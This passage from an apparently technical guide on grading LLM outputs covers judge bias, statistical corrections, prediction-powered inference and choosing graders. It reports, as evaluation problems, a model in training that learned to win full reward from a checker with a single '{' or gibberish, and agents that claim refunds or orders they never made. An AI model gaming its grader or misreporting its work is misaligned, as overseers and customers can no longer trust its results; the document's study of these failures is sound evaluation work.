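The comparisons so far assumed that the grader treats both systems alike. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 80%, but the judge is biased against the second one's style, so it fails 10% of the first system's good outputs and 15% of the second's. With *b* at 0.20 for both, the scores are 76% and 72%. If the team corrects both scores with the first system's error rates, it gets 80% and 74%. The correction increases the false difference from 4 points to almost 6.

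More data makes this worse. With 2,200 outputs from each system, a standard test would find a significant difference between these two equally good systems about 86% of the time. In simulations of biased judges, Arawjo found that tests on raw verdicts could find a false difference about 37% of the time, even when the judge's agreement with people was high (kappa of 0.81).

A grader's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, Arawjo gave a tool for practising job interviews new style rules that made its written feedback shorter and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25. The simulated judge favoured longer feedback, so it scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. The judge's scores still correlated strongly with human scores, so someone who checked only that correlation would have trusted the judge and dropped a useful change.

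James Fiedler studied the effect on corrected scores in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026). If we correct system A's score with error rates measured on system B, the result is off by

[(1 − θ_A)(*b*_A − *b*_B) − θ_A(*a*_A − *a*_B)] / *J*_B.

The shared correction is risky because it divides by *J*. A mismatch of a few points in *a* causes a modest error if *J* is 0.9 and an error three times as large if *J* is 0.3.

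Fiedler's simulations compared two models with a true difference of five points. In one series, the judge's overall quality varied, but its *J* was always 0.05 higher for the second model. Intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often even with a judge of moderate quality, and more often with worse judges. In another series, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and the gap in *J* between the two models grew. Once that gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

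Fiedler then tried real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key gave the true accuracy, so the test needed no human labelling. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

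| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the error. The judge had failed about 25% of Gemma's good answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with a corrected difference of −21.8. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because *J* was very low for Gemma's answers.

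This case is extreme because the judge could barely tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. The mathematics result is more worrying for ordinary use. The judge's *J* was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, so a routine check would not have found a problem. The two models were almost exactly equal, yet both the raw and the shared-correction intervals excluded zero. Someone who trusted either interval would have ranked Qwen first because of the judge's errors. An interval for the difference in *J* that includes zero doesn't show that the error rates are equal, and when systems are this close, a small difference in error rates is enough to decide the ranking.

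Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, even though the judge overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. A team that looked only at the difference would have thought the judge was very accurate.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, and the difference between the two values, with intervals. This requires labelling outputs from both systems, so a shared correction saves much less work. If *J* is low or clearly differs between the systems, the team should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable result.

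### Prediction-powered estimation

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, *prediction-powered inference*, in a 2023 paper of the same name. It combines a few measurements with many machine predictions, without estimating *a* and *b*. People label a random sample of the system's outputs, and the judge grades all the outputs. The team subtracts the judge's average from the people's average on the labelled sample, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the rest. In the earlier example, people passed 80% of the 200 labelled outputs and the judge passed 76%, so the team adds 4 points to the judge's 76% on the other 1,000. A poor judge makes the interval wider but, with enough labels, doesn't bias the result. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen from the data. For a useless judge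 the weight is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

For the same 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts, the methods compare like this:

| Method | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 7.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, original version | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, with the best weight (0.51) | ± 4.4 points |

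Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, even the original prediction-powered version has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the best weight, the 200 labels in this example give an estimate as precise as about 310 labels would without a judge. Arawjo gives a formula for this gain, which depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's, here 0.43. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when this value is about 0.4 or higher and not worth using when it is below 0.2, and recommends at least 30 labels for each system.

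Unlike prediction-powered estimation, the Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from a set of outputs with a different share of good ones, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the 200 labels came from an older system that was right only half the time. The judge would have passed 55% of its outputs, so the original prediction-powered method would subtract 5 points instead of adding 4 and report 71%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 80%. Prediction-powered estimation therefore needs new labels for a random sample of each system's outputs. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, which is another reason to keep the labels for tuning the judge separate.

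In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ gave a difference of −0.9 points (−8.4 to +5.9), close to the true +0.3, with the same total number of labels as the shared correction. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but gave +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7), about three times the true difference of +4.8. The second judge led to almost the same overestimate, which suggests that Gemma happened to do unusually well on the labelled questions. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval (+9.0 to +19.5), but neither interval contained the true difference.

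*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings measured in its experiments were even smaller.

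## Choosing the simplest grader that catches the failure

A team should rule out any grader whose measured errors would keep the evaluation from detecting the change that matters, then choose the remaining one that takes the least time and money to build, run and debug. A more accurate grader is rarely worth the extra time and money.

Anthropic similarly recommends deterministic graders, which return the same verdict on the same input, wherever they work. It suggests using model graders where they are necessary or add flexibility, and human graders sparingly, for validation. This advice comes from experience with its own products and customers, not from a measured comparison of graders.

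hamel.dev bases its advice on cost. Simple assertions and comparisons with a reference answer are cheap to build and maintain. A model judge needs 100 or more labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and experts in the subject. It therefore makes sense only for problems that the team will work on repeatedly. The gap is a little smaller than this suggests, because measuring the errors of a phrase search takes labels too.

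A model grader is also harder to debug, because the program that reads the judge's reply can fail too. One version of the sample code in Anthropic's *Create strong empirical evaluations*, which uses Claude 3 Opus as the judge, contains the substring mistake described earlier, so it passes every output that the judge marks "incorrect".

### The decision in four steps

1. Find out where the failure shows. If it shows in the text itself, try a string grader. If a program can compute it or find it in the final state, try a code grader. If people can recognise it only by reading and judging, use a model grader.
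2. Decide how much error is tolerable. Take the smallest change that would affect a decision and the number of outputs available, then use the sample-size formula from the previous section to see which error rates are low enough.
3. Build the cheapest candidate and measure its errors on labelled outputs.
4. Move to a more expensive grader only if the labelled outputs justify it.

A one-sentence requirement often covers several kinds of failure. An agent fails "The agent should confirm the refund politely" if the refund isn't in the database, the reply doesn't confirm it, or the tone is impolite. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on checking agents' transcripts, recommends separating the rules that a program can check from those that need judgement, and using a suitable grader for each.

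For step 4, the team needs three pieces of evidence. The simpler grader must misgrade some labelled outputs in a way that a small repair doesn't fix. The more complex grader must grade those outputs correctly without making as many new mistakes elsewhere. And the improvement must be large enough for the evaluation to detect a change it would otherwise miss.

### Three failures of one support agent

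Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers by text message and can issue refunds. Staff have noticed three problems: stray formatting marks in messages, claims about refunds that nobody issued, and a dismissive tone. All the figures for this agent are invented.

**Formatting marks.** The model writes Markdown, a notation in which two asterisks on each side make a word bold and a `#` starts a heading. Text messages show these marks as they are. The simplest grader searches for an asterisk. A slightly more careful one uses this pattern, with `^` matching the start of any line:

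```text
\*\*[^*]+\*\*|^#{1,6} 
```

It looks for text between double asterisks, or for one to six `#` signs followed by a space at the start of a line.

| Reply | Right verdict | Search for an asterisk | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your `**refund**` is on its way" | fail | fail | fail |
| "`# How to return an item`" | fail | pass | fail |
| "Dial `*100#` to check your balance" | pass | fail | pass |
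| "Order #4512 has shipped" | pass | pass | pass |

A model judge would check the same text for the same marks. On the marks that the pattern covers, the judge can at best be as accurate as the pattern, and it requires a model call for each reply. If the agent starts writing Markdown links, the team can add a third alternative to the pattern and regrade the stored replies in seconds.

An agent fails if it tells a customer that the company has issued a refund when the database contains no refund for that order. Neither the claim nor the missing refund is a failure by itself. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the agent issues 300 refunds and reports all of them correctly. In the other 700 it issues none, but in 20 of them it claims that it did.

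| Grader | Conversations flagged | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search that finds every claim of a refund | 320 | 20 |
| Database check that fails every conversation without a refund | 700 | 20 |
| Database check, then one question to a model | about 26 | 19 |

The third grader passes the 300 conversations with a refund in the database. For the rest, it shows a model the agent's replies and asks whether they say that the company has already issued a refund. The prompt explains that promising a later refund or passing the request to a colleague doesn't count. For the table, we assume that the model recognises 95% of claims that a refund has been issued and wrongly flags 1% of conversations without such a claim.

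A judge that reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agent was honest could replace all this only if it also had the refund records, because without them it can't tell a true claim from a false one. Even with the records, it would have to answer the same two questions, and it would need 1,000 long prompts instead of the 700 short ones the narrow question needs.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much the records matter. Ghafouri copied correct runs of medical agents that work with patient records and planted one fault in each copy. In one of the eight kinds of fault, the agent never places the required order but still reports it as done. Six judge models then graded the faulty and correct runs. The table gives Youden's *J* for the faults that left the final answer unchanged.

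| What the judge saw besides the task | *J* | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Final answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| The same, plus responses from the record system | 0.81 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

Including the agent's reasoning made the prompt longer without improving *J*. On faults that changed the answer, it lowered *J* from 0.68 to 0.59. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the planted faults. But all the correct runs had already passed a strict rule-based check before the experiment, so they are poor evidence of how often such rules reject correct runs.

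State checks can also miss false statements by the agent. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, warns that an agent can satisfy a pass-or-fail check while misreporting the final state, and pairs such checks with a model's review of the transcript. In the shop, when the correct outcome is no refund, an agent that issues none would pass a plain database check even if it told the customer that the money was on its way.

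**A dismissive tone.** A list of phrases such as "calm down" and "as I already said" misses "Most people manage to read the instructions". It also flags "You don't need to calm down, you have every right to be upset". No program can look up dismissiveness in a database, so the team writes a rubric for a model grader:

```text
Fail the reply if it does any of these:
- blames the customer without support from the conversation
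- treats the problem as unimportant
- refuses to help without giving a reason or a next step
A short reply is not dismissive. Neither is a refusal with a reason.
```

Suppose 8% of replies are dismissive. The team wants to detect a new version that halves that rate and can grade 1,500 replies from each version.

| Grader | Catch rate | False-fail rate | Replies needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
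| List of phrases | 25% | 1% | about 4,050 |
| One judge with the rubric | 85% | 3% | about 1,060 |
| Majority of three judges | 87% | 2.5% | about 960 |

The single judge is the cheapest grader that needs no more than 1,500 replies. The panel costs three times as much and detects nothing that the judge would miss. If the team had 1,000 replies per version, only the panel would nominally qualify. But a catch rate of 87% is hard to distinguish from 85% with a small labelled set, and collecting another 60 replies would be cheaper than tripling the model calls.

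### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

The support agent's failures suited different graders, but sometimes two graders can detect the same failure and make opposite mistakes. This is common with mathematical answers. Rule-based graders seldom pass a wrong answer but fail many right ones, while model judges accept more forms of a right answer but are easier to fool.

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based graders, model graders and a combination of the two on the same answers. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with them (kappa of 0.93).

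The simplest of the three rule-based checkers, which mostly compares strings, had the average recall of 86% mentioned earlier, with precision on passes above 99%. The two that can parse LaTeX averaged 92% and 93% recall.

Recall also fell as the models being graded got stronger, because they solved harder questions with more complicated answers. On general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%. A team that measured its rules' recall on last year's model could therefore underrate a better one.

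The researchers then gave language models the answers that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checker, had rejected. General-purpose models of up to 7 billion parameters recognised 49% to 59% of the correct answers among them, and models trained to check answers recognised 62% to 86%. The next table shows results on all answers from one strong model, averaged over the four datasets. The small general model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. General-Verifier is the same size but was trained to compare answers.

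| Grader | Precision on passes | Recall (1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99% | 93% |
| Small general model alone | 98% | 76% |
| Math-Verify, then the small general model | 98% | 96% |
| General-Verifier alone | 99% | 97% |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 99% | 99% |

The small general model alone was worse than the rules it would have replaced, partly because it overthought easy cases, but it still helped as a second check on answers the rules rejected. Combining the two is also cheaper than sending every answer to a model. Given 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, Math-Verify would reject about 26, and the model would have to check only those.

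These graders produced different results when used to train a model. With the small general model as the second opinion, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a more accurate checker. It did better on the fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it averaged 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the model in training had learned to earn full marks with a single "{" or a string of gibberish.

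This danger is smaller in an evaluation because the system isn't trained on the grader's verdicts. It grows if a team tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Checkers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool.

How much a model checker helps depends heavily on the answers being graded. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model checker called General-Verifier and tested it on 50,000 answers from many subjects. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify passed 22.2% of them, and General-Verifier passed 78.7%. In one example, the rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" because the reference was "4.9 J", although the two units are equivalent for work.

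Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had labelled all 50,000 answers as correct, so the test could reveal only false fails. A grader that passed every answer would have scored 100%. General-Verifier had also been trained on Gemini's labels, which gave it an advantage at agreeing with them.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of checker on 750 answers to mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. General-Verifier did worse on these than the best set of rules.

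| Answers | Math-Verify, share of correct answers passed | General-Verifier, share of correct answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics datasets (Huang and colleagues) | 93% | 97% |
| Many subjects, labelled by Gemini (Ma and colleagues) | 22% | 79% |
| Hard-to-verify mathematics (Tao and colleagues) | 39% or 68%, depending on the implementation | 50% |

On the hard problems, the better rule implementation passed no wrong answers, while General-Verifier passed 6.3% of them. A team with answers like these should try that implementation before paying for a model. The same two graders can perform almost equally or very differently, so a published comparison is a reason to test a model checker but doesn't adequately replace the test.

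### Combining several checks

Most products can fail in more than one way, so an evaluation needs a rule for combining several graders' verdicts into one result. Anthropic describes three options: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two.

Requiring an output to pass every check makes sense when any one of the faults would spoil it, but the false fails add up. If three checks each fail 5% of good outputs and their errors are independent, a flawless system would score 0.95³, or 86%, so the combined false-fail rate is 14%. If all three checks wrongly fail the same outputs, the combined rate stays at 5%. To keep it at 5% when errors are independent, each check can have a false-fail rate of at most 1.7%.

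A faulty output, by contrast, passes only if the checks miss every fault in it. If each check misses 10% of the faults it looks for, an output with one fault passes about 9% of the time (0.10 × 0.95²), because the relevant check must miss the fault and the other two must not fail the output by mistake. An output with all three faults passes only once in 1,000 times.

For the support agent, the formatting pattern wrongly fails almost no good conversations, the refund check fails about 0.7% of them, and the tone judge fails 3%. Together they fail about 3.7%, mostly because of the judge. Improving the judge's rubric would do more to make the overall score trustworthy than changing the other two checks.

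Weights allow a good result in one area to make up for a bad one in another, which isn't always acceptable. Suppose the refund check is worth 0.5, tone 0.3 and formatting 0.2, and the agent needs 0.5 to pass. An agent that lies about a refund politely and in plain text would pass with 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fail that agent but still pass a reply whose only fault is formatting. It's easier to understand a mixed rule in which the refund check must pass and the other two contribute to a quality score.

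Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Keeping the separate verdicts helps whichever scoring rule the team uses. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) reports a score for each category as well as a total, so users can see whether a failed test or a judge's opinion lowered the total.

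Running cheap checks first saves money, because an output that fails a required check doesn't need an expensive one. The PETSc framework leaves its quality assessments, most of which use a model, until the last stage. In a sequence, a second grader can also overturn the first one's verdict, and the effect depends on which verdicts it rechecks. The table assumes two graders that each fail 10% of good outputs and pass 20% of bad ones, with independent errors.

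| Design | False-fail rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 20% |
| Second grader rechecks the fails and can pass them | 1% | 36% |
| Second grader rechecks the passes and can fail them | 19% | 4% |

Rechecking failed answers works well in mathematics because the rules often fail correct answers but almost never pass wrong ones. If the first grader is too lenient, the team should recheck the passes. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) did this for a competition in extracting skills from text. A second judge from a different model family reviewed 31,557 items that the first judge had let through the early stages, and lowered the grade of 6,449. The second judge added only about 1% to the number of model calls. But in a blind review, the resulting labels behaved almost the same as those from an earlier set-up with one judge, so changing a fifth of the reviewed grades may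 not have improved the labels much.

A third kind of sequence sends an output to a more expensive judge only when the cheap one has low confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with their fast classifier, Jev, first and the best language model as the fallback. On six sets of graded items, the sequence cost 16% to 48% as much as the language model alone and was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate. On a seventh set, Jev was already better than the language model, and the sequence cost 6.6% as much while being 1.2 points more accurate. The team has to choose the minimum confidence at which to accept Jev's verdict, and a level that works best on the tuning data may do worse on new items.

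A model judge can also help build a code check that costs less to run. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that inspect the state of 33 desktop applications. An agent did about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and both the program and a language model graded the results criterion by criterion. When they disagreed and the program was at fault, the researchers' system repaired the program. The programs do the grading in the finished benchmark, and they agreed with people more closely than a model judge did, especially when success depended on details that screenshots don't show.

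### Does easy grading distort what we measure?

A preference for simple graders can influence which failures a team looks for. Counting formatting marks takes a minute, while grading for a dismissive tone takes a rubric and 100 labels, so a busy team may only count formatting marks. The agent's score would then keep rising even as the agent got ruder. It helps to choose the failure before the grader, keep a list of known failures that have no grader yet, and check a few outputs for them by hand.

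Benchmark designers are also tempted to favour tasks that are easy to grade. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues first proposed tasks without looking at what their programs could check. But they kept only tasks whose outcome a program could inspect, which excludes tasks that depend on whether a document is well written.

Multiple choice is the clearest example of a format chosen because it is easy to grade. Anthropic's older documentation lists it among the ways to structure questions for automatic grading, and recommends many questions with a slightly weaker signal over a few graded by hand. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the format changes what a test measures. A model that sees the options has to tell the right answer from wrong ones, but users need it to produce the right answer without being given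 options.

They began by training a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

These results show that the options contain clues, though not that ordinary models rely on them when they can also read the question.

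For the main comparison, the researchers removed the options and let models answer freely. A second model decided whether each answer matched the reference, a method they call *answer matching*. On hard questions from MATH, which has both multiple-choice and free-response versions, they compared each grading method's verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which adjusts for chance much as kappa does.

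| Method | Agreement with the rule-based checker |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching answers with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching answers with the reference | 0.98 |

A tiny model given the reference answer graded far better than a model nearly 400 times its size that didn't have it. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often gave the model credit for the wrong questions. The high scores for matching measure agreement with a rule-based checker, which makes the mistakes described in earlier sections. On these questions, the rules could have done the grading without a model.

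The stronger case for answer matching comes from questions answered in ordinary language, where rules do badly. People graded 800 free answers from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Small matching models agreed with these graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with one another. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of several models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost about the same or less, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

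If an evaluation is meant to measure free answers, multiple choice is unsuitable, however simple it is to grade, because choosing an option is a different task from writing an answer. The simplest suitable grader may be a small model that checks whether each free answer matches the reference answer.

Answer matching has limits too. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the original questions because they had several correct answers or made no sense without the options. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics, so the selection again favored questions that are easy to grade. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Until someone tests this, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that excels only at answer matching.
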